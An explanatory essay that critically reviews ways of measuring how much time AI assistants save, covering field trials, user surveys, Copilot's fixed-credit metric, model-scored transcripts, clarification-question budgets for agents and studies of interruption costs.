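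A Danish study covers a broader set of employers but was not a randomised trial. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, in 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, and compared changes for workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with changes for those whose employers did not. They estimated an average time saving of 3%, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and could rule out effects larger than 1%.

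The time saving in this result comes from what workers said in the surveys, while the hours and earnings come from records. The reported saving is compatible with unchanged hours, because a person who saves an hour and fills it with other work has the same recorded hours as before. According to the records, chatbots had not shortened the working week by the end of 2024, but we can't tell from them whether people got more done in it.

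### Asking users

Self-reports are the cheapest of the four methods and cover any kind of task, but they also produce some of the largest estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast, so an hour's task would take 20 minutes. METR also asked, in three different ways, how much more valuable their work had become, but the median answers were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times.

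These answers could be roughly right, as the tools had improved a great deal since the 2025 trial. There are several reasons to doubt their size, though:

- METR wrote two of its value questions so that people should give equivalent answers, and the answers differed noticeably.
- METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between perceived and measured time in the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.
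- Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated it.

Only about 2% of the people METR cold-emailed took part, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's staff could also have been too cautious or done different work from the other participants, so their lower answers aren't conclusive.

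Subtracting a known bias from users' own estimates of time saved is unreliable, because there is no reason to expect the bias to stay the same. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought they were 20% faster with AI but were 19% slower, a gap of 39 percentage points. That gap comes from 16 people using one generation of tools, and METR knew of no other study that had compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same quantity. Some of the developers found working with AI less effortful, and people may partly mistake ease for speed. If so, the bias would depend on how pleasant the tool is to use.

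Self-reports are more useful when the same people answer the same questions repeatedly, because the trend can still be informative if people exaggerate by a similar amount each year. METR's respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. However, they gave both answers in the same sitting, so the 2025 estimate relies on memory.

### A fixed number of minutes for each feature

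A company that wants a figure on a dashboard every month cannot run a trial every month, so it may decide in advance what each use of a feature is worth. Microsoft does this with a metric called Copilot assisted hours, which it offers to managers who want to know what they are getting for their money. The software counts what employees did with Copilot over the past 28 days and converts it into time:

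| Use of Copilot | Credit |
|---|---|
| Summary of an hour-long meeting | 1 hour |
| Search for information | 6 minutes |
| Creating something, such as a slide deck or blog post | 6 minutes |

An employee who summarises two hour-long meetings, makes ten searches and creates five drafts would have 120 + 60 + 30 = 210 assisted minutes, or 3.5 assisted hours.

This total adds an estimated time saving to the length of a meeting. The six minutes for a search is an estimated saving, because Microsoft's research found that people retrieved information six minutes faster with Copilot. The hour for the meeting is the meeting's full length. An employee saves that hour only if they would otherwise have attended, stayed away because of the summary, and needed no time to read it. But the total also counts a full hour for someone who sat through the whole meeting and then asked for a list of action points,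 and for someone who would have skipped the meeting anyway without needing to catch up.

The metric measures how much people use certain features, weighted by a rough guess at their importance. Microsoft calls the hours "assisted", not "saved", and says that Copilot's value goes beyond time. It also says that the six minutes credited for creating something is a broad estimate and probably too low. That may well be true for a slide deck that someone uses, but one they throw away gets the same credit. Since the credits are constants, the total rises only when people use Copilot more, which makes it an engagement metric expressed in hours. Microsoft advises managers to work on increasing it, but this has the same weakness as setting a target for messages sent.

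The other figures on the dashboard don't provide a check on this. Microsoft (2024) offers a favourable explanation for changes in either direction in its guide to interpreting them. More hours in meetings may mean meetings have become more valuable, and fewer may mean they have become more efficient. A figure that could count in Copilot's favour whether it rises or falls is not evidence of time saved. Microsoft also sensibly warns that Copilot is very likely not the only cause of any change.

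A company could make fixed credits more useful by taking them from randomised trials of each kind of task, including failed attempts. The credits would still be averages, so they would be wrong for most individuals, and the company would have to re-estimate them whenever the product changed.

### Having a model read the transcripts

An AI model can read a transcript of what a person asked for and received, and estimate how long a professional would have needed for the same work. This replaces the fixed credit with a separate estimate for each task. Anthropic had Claude do this for 100,000 conversations in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Claude also estimated how many minutes the user had spent, based on the number and complexity of the messages and plausible reading and typing speeds. By its estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes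 without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

Both sides of the subtraction are therefore guesses by a model. Anthropic tested the estimates of unaided time on 1,000 software tasks with known completion times. On a logarithmic scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the real times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. This is respectable, since the model was given only a title and a short description of each task, while the developers knew the code. But Claude's guesses were too high for short tasks and too low for long ones, and more often too high overall. Rewording the question barely changed the answers, so the estimates are consistent, though not necessarily correct.

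The larger problem is time outside the chat. Anthropic says it could not account for the work people do to check an answer or finish it. If a task would take 90 minutes alone and the person spends 18 minutes in the conversation, the saving is 80%. If they then spend another 30 minutes correcting the result in a word processor, they have spent 48 minutes in total and the saving falls to 47%. If the task would have taken them only 45 minutes alone, they have lost 3 minutes. The transcript could be identical in all three cases. Anthropic also points out that earlier randomised trials had mostly found smaller savings, of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss.

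The first estimates also assumed, in effect, that the work succeeded. Anthropic later had Claude judge whether it had, and halved its forecast of productivity gains as a result, according to the technology news site The Decoder. For requests that came through other companies' software, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. In chats, the success rate fell more slowly with task length, perhaps because people can correct the model as they go. Newer models are likely to succeed more often, but estimates of time saved still need this correction for any model that sometimes fails.

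An 80% saving per task and the 3% saving in the Danish survey can both be true. If people use an assistant for tasks that would otherwise take up 4% of their week, and save 80% of that time, they save about 3% of the week. The two studies differ in other ways, but much of the apparent disagreement between studies of AI and productivity arises because some divide the time saved by the time the tasks would have taken, and others divide it by the whole week.

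METR (2026) tried a similar method on agents, with better information about the users. It collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. To estimate the time people spent, it divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which a person had typed at least one message. A window counted only once even if the person was directing three agents at the time. This is closer to attended time than session length would be, but it is crude, because a message that takes five seconds to type counts as ten minutes, while half an hour spent reading code without typing isn't counted.

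OpenAI's GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful part of the output. Failed and abandoned work earned no credit, but the time people spent on it still counted against the agent, as it should. In practice, GPT-5 tended to count work as successful when a person left without complaining. Search companies face the same difficulty when somebody leaves a results page without clicking.

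Dividing one estimate by the other gave speed-ups of about 1.5 to 13 times for the seven people. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates METR had for comparison, and were usually higher. When several of the staff estimated their own speed-up at the end of the day, every answer was lower than the figure from the transcripts. In the 2025 trial, by contrast, people's own impressions were far too favourable.

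The person with the highest factor kept more than two main agents running at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running several agents at once may be a real advantage that METR's trials could have missed, because developers in them mostly worked on one task at a time. But METR describes these factors as a soft upper bound. They cover only the work for which people chose to use the agent. Someone who is four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets through 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours of work in eight, which is 2.5 times as much as usual.

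### Tasks that nobody would have done otherwise

Transcripts can give only an upper bound for another reason too, which better models would not remove. People do more of a task when it takes less time. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of a software engineer with an eight-hour day. Without AI, a document and a code change each take an hour, and the engineer does four of each. AI halves the time for a code change but does not speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now completes four documents and eight code changes.

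The estimated time saved depends on which tasks are counted. Without AI, an engineer would have spent 8 hours on one set of tasks. The same tasks would take 6 hours with AI, a saving of 2 hours. With AI, the engineer actually spent 8 hours on a different set, which would have taken 12 hours without it, an apparent saving of 4 hours. Transcripts and fixed credits both count the second set, because they only record what people actually did. But the engineer never had 12 hours and would not have made eight code changes without AI.

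METR expresses these results as ratios and shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the increase in the value of the work lies between them:

increase on old tasks ≤ increase in value ≤ increase on new tasks

The limits are 8 ÷ 6, a gain of 33%, and 12 ÷ 8, a gain of 50%. Suppose the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes, so that many of one and few of the other are not worth much. The value then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, a gain of 41%. If a code change would have taken five hours without AI and takes one with it, the gains are 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. The gap widens as the assistant improves, so the method overstates the gains from the best assistants most.

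The inequality assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly, which the developers in the 2025 trial did not. If people choose AI for tasks where it slows them down, the order can reverse. I would still be wary of any figure for time saved that is reported without the list of tasks it refers to.

There is some evidence on how common such extra work is. In a small sample from METR's transcript study, one staff member judged that 3.5 of eight code changes were work they would not have done without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the time all eight would supposedly have taken without it. METR also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which employees said the same of 27% of their work with Claude. The research group Epoch AI had AI models judge the output of engineers who use coding agents. It treats its estimates as an upper bound, because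 without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

Such work may be worth doing. An engineer who finally builds a small tool for viewing data benefits from having it, but has not saved the two days it would have taken to build by hand.

### Where the saved minutes go

Even when the estimate for one person's task is correct, some of the time saved goes into repairing the output afterwards. In the 2025 trial, the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to clean up its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it. The trial's totals included this work and any revisions a colleague later asked for, whereas a transcript would have left out anything done outside the chat.

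The trial did not count the time of the colleague who reviewed the code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides evidence on code review by comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using 300 million recorded events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Both simple assistants and agents increased the amount of coding people did, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. An MIT Sloan article similarly reports that developers with AI write much more code, but the amount of software they release rises less.

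Software tools record the work of reviewing, but in most offices nobody would notice if it increased. If an assistant saves one person 30 minutes on a report but makes it longer and vaguer, and five colleagues each need 8 more minutes to read it, the group loses 10 minutes, even though the author's own figures show a saving of 30. A company measuring whether an assistant saves its employees time should therefore measure whole teams, or at least include the people who receive the work.

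Some of the remaining time goes into new tasks. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of a 2026 version of the Danish study, reports that one in five users at workplaces that supported chatbots had taken on new tasks, including drafting content, fitting AI into existing workflows and reviewing its output. The last two exist only because of the assistant, so the time they take should arguably be subtracted from the time saved. The researchers again found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours.

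More than 80% of the workers in the Danish survey said they used the time they saved for more work, and fewer than 10% said they took it off, according to the news site Futurism. These are survey answers about small amounts of time, and people may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they took time off. But the answers fit the official records, in which working hours did not fall. An employee can save an hour a week by every method described above without working fewer hours.

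This is partly a result of studying employees, whose saved time belongs at least in part to their employer. A person who finishes their own tax return early can decide what to do with the evening. But the trials and records cover paid work, so there are few measurements of how much time assistants save people in private life, or of what people do with that time.

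## Clarification burden: counting questions and weighing them

Answering an assistant's questions is part of attended time. In the trip example, it took 2 of the 15 minutes. Most studies that measure this clarification burden count the questions per task, the turns per task (a turn is one message from either side), or the requests that the person had to answer more than once.

Questions are easy to count from a log, but a count gives every question the same weight. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two customer-service agents that each ask one question. One asks the customer to confirm their only order, which it could have looked up. The other asks the customer to approve a replacement, a decision only the customer can make. If a company scored its agents on how few questions they asked, dropping either question would improve the score by the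 same amount. But dropping the confirmation would save the customer a little trouble, while dropping the request for approval could leave them with a product they do not want.

### Weights fitted to user satisfaction

Researchers working on spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services for train times, faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed scoring a system by its success at the task minus the costs of the dialogue:

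performance = α × N(κ) − [w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …]

Here κ is task success, or how often the system and the caller ended up with the right details, corrected for matches expected by chance. Each c is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. N converts each quantity into standard deviations from its average, so costs in different units can be added. Users rate their satisfaction, and a regression finds the weights α and w that best predict the ratings.

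Walker and colleagues illustrate this with two train services. Service A asks the caller to confirm each detail, while service B builds its guess into the next question and relies on the caller to object if it is wrong. A sample call takes 23 utterances with A and 10 with B, but A gets more of the details right. For 16 invented users, the regression gave a weight of 0.40 to task success and 0.78 to repair utterances. The total number of utterances dropped out because it rose and fell almost exactly with the repairs. When the two services have to correct a misheard departure city, their scores are

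A: 0.40 × 0.71 − 0.78 × 0.72 = −0.28

B: 0.40 × (−0.71) − 0.78 × (−0.94) = 0.45

so B does better although it succeeds less often. Since the data are invented, the weights are not evidence of what real callers want.

According to *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020), most evaluations of task-oriented dialogue systems follow *PARADISE*. The review gives the number of turns as an example of a cost. Walker and colleagues had warned against reusing the weights for other systems or tasks. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes experiments that support this warning. The method predicted satisfaction much better for one system than for another and could not distinguish between different groups of users.

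Fitting the weights to real users is clearly better than choosing them by hand, but each weight applies to a whole category of utterance. If the category is "questions", confirming the customer's only order gets the same weight as proposing a replacement.

### A cost for each question

Zhang and colleagues, at Columbia University and Oracle, instead score every question by its content. They first decide which messages count. Any optional request for input after the customer's initial request counts, whether it is a clarification, a confirmation or a suggestion that the customer has to respond to. Requests that the company's rules require, such as checking the customer's identity, don't count unless the same message also includes an optional one. An AI model sorts the messages, and on 100 test cases it agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other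 (90%).

Each message that counts then has an attention cost of

cost = 1 + (1 − readability ÷ 20) + (1 − value ÷ 10)

Another AI model, the judge, provides both scores. Readability is high if the message is short, makes clear what the agent needs, asks for one thing and has no jargon to decode. The judge scores value from the conversation up to the question, without the reply. Value is high only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't find it with its tools, the task needs it, and the user can supply it.

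Suppose the proposed replacement scores 16 out of 20 for readability and 8 out of 10 for value. Its burden is 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. If the confirmation of the only order is equally readable but scores 1 for value, its burden is 1 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.1 units. Wording it in the company's internal jargon might lower its readability to 8 and raise the burden to 2.5.

Every question adds between 1 and 3 units of burden, so a completely pointless and unreadable one counts as much as three perfect ones. Zhang and colleagues chose this scale in advance rather than deriving it from measured time. The scale probably understates the burden of requests that take real work to answer. Finding an old receipt may take ten minutes and choosing a colour five seconds, but the request for the receipt can count at most three times as much.

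The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Two annotators compared 80 pairs of messages for readability and another 80 for value, and the judge agreed with them 90% of the time on both. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the readability pairs and 87.5% of the value pairs. Grok-4.6, given the same instructions, agreed with the annotators on only 76.9% of the value pairs. The comparison favours GPT-5.6-Sol because the researchers developed the instructions with it, but a different judge should still be tested against people before use. GPT-5.6-Sol also preferred the wording of OpenAI's models slightly more than the annotators did. This bias matters when comparing models from different companies, but much less when comparing one model with and without a limit on its questions.

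Even if a judge scores single questions well, its scores might not reflect how tiring a whole conversation is. Two other annotators therefore read 120 pairs of complete conversations without seeing the scores. In half of the pairs, one conversation contained more questions. The annotators found its questions more burdensome in 90.8% of answers, but found the conversation as a whole more tiring in only 62.5%, where guessing would give 50%. In the other half, both conversations had the same number of questions, and the annotators picked the one with the higher attention cost as more tiring in 75% of the answers that expressed a preference.

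Almost all of that agreement came from the value score, which alone matched 73.6% of the answers. Readability alone matched 57.3% and the number of words in the questions 56.7%, neither clearly better than guessing. People seem to mind pointless questions more than long ones. However, the paired conversations differed much less in readability than in value, so the test could easily have missed an effect of readability. The annotators were also reading other people's conversations, so the questions hadn't interrupted them.

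### What a limit on questions saves

The main experiment tested eight AI models on 382 tasks in retail, airline and telecom customer service and in an online shop, with three attempts at each task. GPT-5.5 played the customer and revealed details only when the agent asked for them. In the shop, the customer might start with "Find me milks & creams" and withhold the dietary requirements, package size and price limit. An interruption budget capped the number of optional messages. Once an agent had used it up, the software refused further questions and told the agent to continue with what it knew.

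Without a limit, the agents sent 2.84 optional messages per task. The table shows average results, with task reward scored from 0 to 100.

| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Task reward | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| 2 | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| 1 | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
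| 0 | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |

Agents that asked no questions earned 35.4 points. Unlimited questions added 14.0 points, while one question per task added only 6.9, about half of that gain. This share is a better guide to how much the limit hurts the user than the share of total reward kept, which a company could truthfully advertise as 86%.

Whether a limit of three questions benefits people depends on how much they value their attention. Without the limit, agents asked additional questions that earned 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention, about half the average for all questions. The limit therefore benefits only people who would give up more than about two points to save one unit of attention. The study does not establish whether most customers would.

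The savings are smaller if the required requests count too. Without a limit, customers had to respond to 3.44 required requests per task on top of the optional ones. If each adds one unit of burden, the budgets of one, two and three questions save about 38%, 27% and 17%. This count seems closer to the customer's experience, since a request for an order number takes the same effort whether or not company policy requires it. But it is less useful for improving the agent, which cannot drop those requests.

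Agents with a budget of one message also combined questions more often. About 64% of their optional messages contained several questions, compared with 53% when there was no limit. Counting individual questions instead of messages lowers the saving only slightly, from 70% to 68%. Combining questions may explain why a single message kept 93% of the gain from asking in the shop, where an agent can ask for size, colour and price all at once. In the other three domains, one message kept only 20% to 35%.

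Milder methods did little. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by 16%. The researchers' version of a value-of-information filter, which lets a question through if the expected benefit of the answer is high enough, did not reduce it at all.

Results varied more between models than between budgets. Without a limit, GPT-6 Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than 7 points of reward per unit of attention cost, and no other model gained more than 3.3. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 sent 5.7 optional messages per task and scored 5.5 points more than when it asked nothing, while GPT-6 Astra sent 1.6 and scored 31.9 points more. The number of questions an agent asks is a poor guide to how much it gains from them. However, GPT-6 Astra also sent nearly 12 exempt messages per task, so its customers had much more to do than answer its optional questions.

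If each unit of attention is worth three points of reward, the best limit is three questions for GPT-6 Astra, two for Grok-4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, and one for each of the others. A single limit for all models would restrict the ones whose questions are most useful.

### Checking questions against a memory

A budget limits how many questions an agent asks but not which ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested a review step, in which the agent's own model checks each proposed question before the customer sees it. The model uses a memory containing the customer's exact replies, a summary of the task and links to the evidence. It can approve the question, replace it with a better one or block it.

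With the same budgets, the review reduced attention cost by a further 13% and reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge had scored 4 or lower for value, but only 5% of those scored 8 or higher. Without the memory, the review removed good and bad questions at similar rates, and reward was slightly lower than for agents that had no review and used the same amount of attention. The size of the improvement in question value is uncertain, because the improvement was much smaller when Grok-4.6 scored a sample of the same questions.

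The review also added about 8 seconds of model time per task. It avoided about 0.15 messages per task, so users waited roughly 53 extra seconds for each message avoided. That is worthwhile for a user who does something else while waiting, but not for one who is watching the screen.

These results also depend on how forthcoming the customer is. The simulated customers were extremely reserved. If an agent mentioned that it still needed a reservation code but did not directly ask for it, they were told to reply with something like "Okay — what do you need from me?" Many real people would just give the code. In a smaller test on 60 tasks, the researchers used the benchmark's original customer instructions, and asking without a limit took 47% less attention with GPT-6 Astra and 24% less with GPT-4.1. Budgets still saved attention. But the memory review, which had raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by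 11.7 points with reserved customers and a budget of one, now lowered it by 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues do not know which kind of customer is more realistic, and recommend testing with both.

### Questions that agents fail to ask

Attention cost and question value measure only the questions an agent asks. An agent that asks one perfect question but fails to ask six others it needed gets the highest value score and an attention cost of one unit. Its task reward will probably be lower, but a low reward could also come from a bad search or a wrong click.

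Question precision is the share of an assistant's questions that were worth asking. Finding the questions it failed to ask requires a second measure, question recall, which is the share of the gaps only the person could fill that the assistant asked about. Zhang and colleagues could measure something close to recall in the shop because they had given each customer a list of requirements to withhold, 7.1 on average. They counted how many of these the customer disclosed in any reply. Even agents with no limit on their questions obtained only 31.1%, or about two of the seven. Asking too little was a bigger problem in this task than asking too much, which the average of 1.3 optional messages per shopping task does not show.

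With budgets of one to three questions, the memory review lowered recall from 28.3% to 22.6%, and part of the drop remained when the number of questions was the same with and without it. The review had treated options listed on a product page as the customer's preferences. For instance, if the page listed the available waist sizes, the review could block a question about size, even though the page could not show which size the customer wore.

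The researchers then changed the rule to require the review to give a specific reason for blocking a question, such as an earlier answer from the customer. In tests with three models, recall rose from 27.9% to 33.2% and reward from 40.0 to 45.2, but attention cost also rose by almost a fifth and the average value of the questions fell slightly. A comparison based only on attention cost and question value would therefore have favored the old rule, despite its lower recall and reward. In development tests, the new rule appeared to lower reward in retail, so the researchers used it only for the shop.

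*CONTRA* (2026), a study of coding agents, combines precision and recall in a single score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has seven gaps that only the user can fill. An agent that asks only one question, about one of the gaps, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/7, so its F1 is 0.25. An agent that asks about all seven and adds three useless questions has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.82. The score penalises failing to ask about gaps, but it does not measure how much effort the user needs to answer ten questions.

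In *CONTRA*, every method could ask up to five questions. Methods that let the model decide whether to ask often missed necessary questions. Another method, ClarifyGPT, writes several versions of a program and asks about the points where they behave differently, but it asked many unnecessary questions. Calculating recall or F1 requires a list of what the agent should have asked. Researchers can write one when they design a test, but a company doesn't have such a list for a real customer's request.

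### How often deployed agents ask

Figures from actual use are scarce, and the most detailed ones concern coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a summary of the study by the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

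Independent data show a much lower rate. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Claude Code stopped to ask in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Agents asked more often when writing code (6.8% of turns) than when explaining or testing it (2.7%). Cosmic's figure is higher partly because it covers only the hardest tasks. The studies may also define a question differently. The example in *SWE-chat* is a formal menu of options, and a count based on such menus would miss a question at the end of an ordinary reply. The developers were also early adopters of a particular logging tool, so their sessions may not be typical.

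None of these rates reveals whether the questions were worth asking. Anthropic had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

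An agent has to ask the user for a missing password, but it could often run a test itself instead of asking the user to do it. When it asks the user to choose between approaches, the choice may be important to the user or may be one the agent should have made. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) is a case study of one project that used coding agents to speed up low-level code. The agent asked its human partner 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to accept the current state or stop. The project's important improvements came when the human instead asked the agent a question that prompted a new measurement, which the agent could already have made by itself. Counting all 35 questions simply as requests for guidance would miss that many also invited the human to finish early.

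Some evidence suggests that coding agents ask too few questions. In the *SWE-chat* sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that it had failed. A question beforehand might have prevented some of these corrections, especially where the user had to add information that the agent lacked. But the 46% also includes pushback over bugs that neither side had foreseen, which a question would not have prevented.

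## What an interruption costs the person interrupted

A question from an assistant takes time to answer, and if it arrives while the person is busy with something else, it affects that work too. If the person in the trip example was writing a report when the question about dates appeared, they had to leave the report and find their place again afterwards, and the report may have taken longer or turned out worse. The booking log would not record these effects, because they are on a different task.

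Most of the evidence on what people lose when they are interrupted is older than AI assistants. Since the early 1980s, researchers have interrupted people in laboratories and followed them around offices, where the interruptions came from colleagues, telephones and pop-up windows.

### The parts of the cost

The cost of an interruption has five parts, which researchers measure in different ways.

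| Part | What happens | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The person becomes aware of the message | Time from the alert to the first reaction |
| Switching | They leave their task and turn to the message | Often timed together with noticing |
| Dealing with the message | They read it, decide and answer | Time spent in the message's window |
| Getting back | They find their place and regain their pace | Time until the first action on the old task, or the extra time that task takes |
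| Strain | They feel stressed, annoyed or hurried | Ratings on a questionnaire |

The first four parts are amounts of time, so they can be added to attended time, but strain has to be reported as a separate figure. Another effect is mistakes in the interrupted work, which researchers count by checking it.

The two measures of how long people take to resume a task can give different results. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) timed how long people took to return to their own window after closing the interrupting one. This misses any slow rereading that follows. The extra time spent on the whole task includes that rereading, but it is also affected by any change in how people work, such as hurrying. Outside the laboratory, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged people's use of programs and windows, along with incoming messages, to study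 how they suspended and resumed tasks.

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, timed several parts of an interruption in one experiment. They gave 50 people computer tasks of about half a minute each, such as adding four numbers or filling in a registration form. For half of the people, a window covered some of the tasks midway and asked them to choose a headline for a news summary or make a stock-market decision. The other half saw the same windows between tasks.

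In the first group, a task took an average of 29.2 seconds without an interruption and 33.6 seconds with a news summary in the middle, excluding the time spent on the summary. The summary itself took 23.9 seconds, so the interruption added 28.3 seconds in total, about a sixth of which (4.4 seconds) came from slower work on the task. Switching to the window seemed to take little time, since people dealt with it equally quickly whatever they had been doing.

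The slowdown varied a lot between tasks. People lost about 1 second on the registration form but 7.6 seconds on the addition, where they had to keep numbers in their heads. *Measuring the after-effects of disruption on task performance* (2017) also found that interruptions of 30 seconds to 2 minutes had effects of different sizes on reading, visual search and monitoring a situation. A company that counted the same number of seconds lost for every interruption would make the same mistake as one that counts a fixed number of minutes saved for every use of a feature.

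### Faster work under more stress

Adding up the time can also give a badly misleading result. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) describes an experiment in which 48 people, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" interrupted about every two minutes with questions by telephone or instant message. The questions in one set were about human resources, such as how many employees were in the department that day, while those in the other were about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

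| Average result | No interruptions | Questions on the same subject | Questions on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the emails (minutes) | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure (1–20) | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort (1–20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

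People finished the emails about 10% faster when the supervisor kept interrupting them. Their emails were slightly shorter, but just as polite and with no more errors. Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect to lose time to interruptions compensate by working faster and writing less. But after only 20 minutes of interrupted work, they experienced more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. The experiment cannot show whether people would get used to the interruptions or feel worse over a whole day.

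A company that compared two assistants only by how long the emails took would have chosen the one that interrupted every two minutes. Checking for errors would have made that choice look even safer. The problem showed up only in the questionnaire.

The times also exclude the minutes people spent answering the supervisor, which the researchers recorded but did not report. With roughly ten interruptions per set, people finished the emails about 13 to 15 seconds sooner per interruption. If the average interruption lasted longer than that, the whole session took longer than it would have without interruptions. Minutes spent answering an assistant would count as attended time.

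*Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (Conard and Marsh, 2010), a working paper from Sacred Heart University, found the opposite effect on task time. Conard and Marsh had 110 students assemble a 100-piece jigsaw puzzle. One group worked without interruption. The experimenter interrupted a second group once, for a four-minute word search, and a third group four times, for one minute each. Excluding the word search, the puzzle took 20.1 minutes without interruptions, 25.3 with one and 26.1 with four. Conard and Marsh write that both increases were statistically significant, but the markings in their results table support this only for four interruptions.

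The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the two experiments' results. A person in a hurry can write a shorter email, but a jigsaw puzzle always has the same number of pieces. The interruptions were also more disruptive in the puzzle experiment, because people had to move to another table and start a second visual search. The email study also compared each person with themselves, as Xu and Mease recommended for search engines, while the puzzle study compared separate groups, and completion times varied widely within each group.

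The two studies agree more about stress than about time. The full title of the working paper says that interruptions don't affect stress, but students interrupted four times rated the session 2.2 out of 5 for stress, compared with 1.6 for those left alone. This difference was statistically significant and amounts to about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with about 0.6 in the email experiment. The interrupted students' stress stayed below the middle of the scale, and they did not report a significant increase in time pressure.

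The puzzle experiment also raises a problem for any measure that counts interruptions. Four interruptions added hardly more time than one, although people found it somewhat harder to get back into the flow of the puzzle after four. Conard and Marsh conclude that the total time away matters more than the number of interruptions. But both groups were away for four minutes in total, so the experiment did not test the effect of changing that total.

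### Where the 23 minutes come from

The figure of about 23 minutes that often appears in productivity advice comes from Gloria Mark, who also led the email experiment. It does not measure how long people take to regain their concentration after an interruption, although the advice presents it that way.

In an interview published by Gallup, Mark described following 36 managers, analysts, software developers and other office workers for three days. They resumed 81.9% of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. She added that they usually did about two other tasks before returning to the interrupted one.

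*No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) reports very similar results from 24 workers at a company that provided computing and accounting services to financial firms. A researcher sat with each worker for about 26 hours and timed everything they did to the second. The researchers grouped these activities into larger pieces of work, such as fixing a client's problem, and counted an interruption only when it led to a different piece of work. People resumed 77.2% of interrupted work on the same day, after 25 minutes and 26 seconds on average. The average was 22 minutes and 37 seconds when somebody or something else had interrupted them, and 29 minutes and 1 second when they had interrupted themselves. Before resuming, they worked on an average of 2.26 other pieces of work.

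These times cover the whole period between leaving a task and returning to it, most of which people spend on other work rather than on trying to concentrate. Suppose an analyst puts a report aside at 10:00 to take a client's call, fixes the client's problem, and reopens the report at 10:25. The study would record 25 minutes, even if the analyst needed only ten seconds to find the right paragraph.

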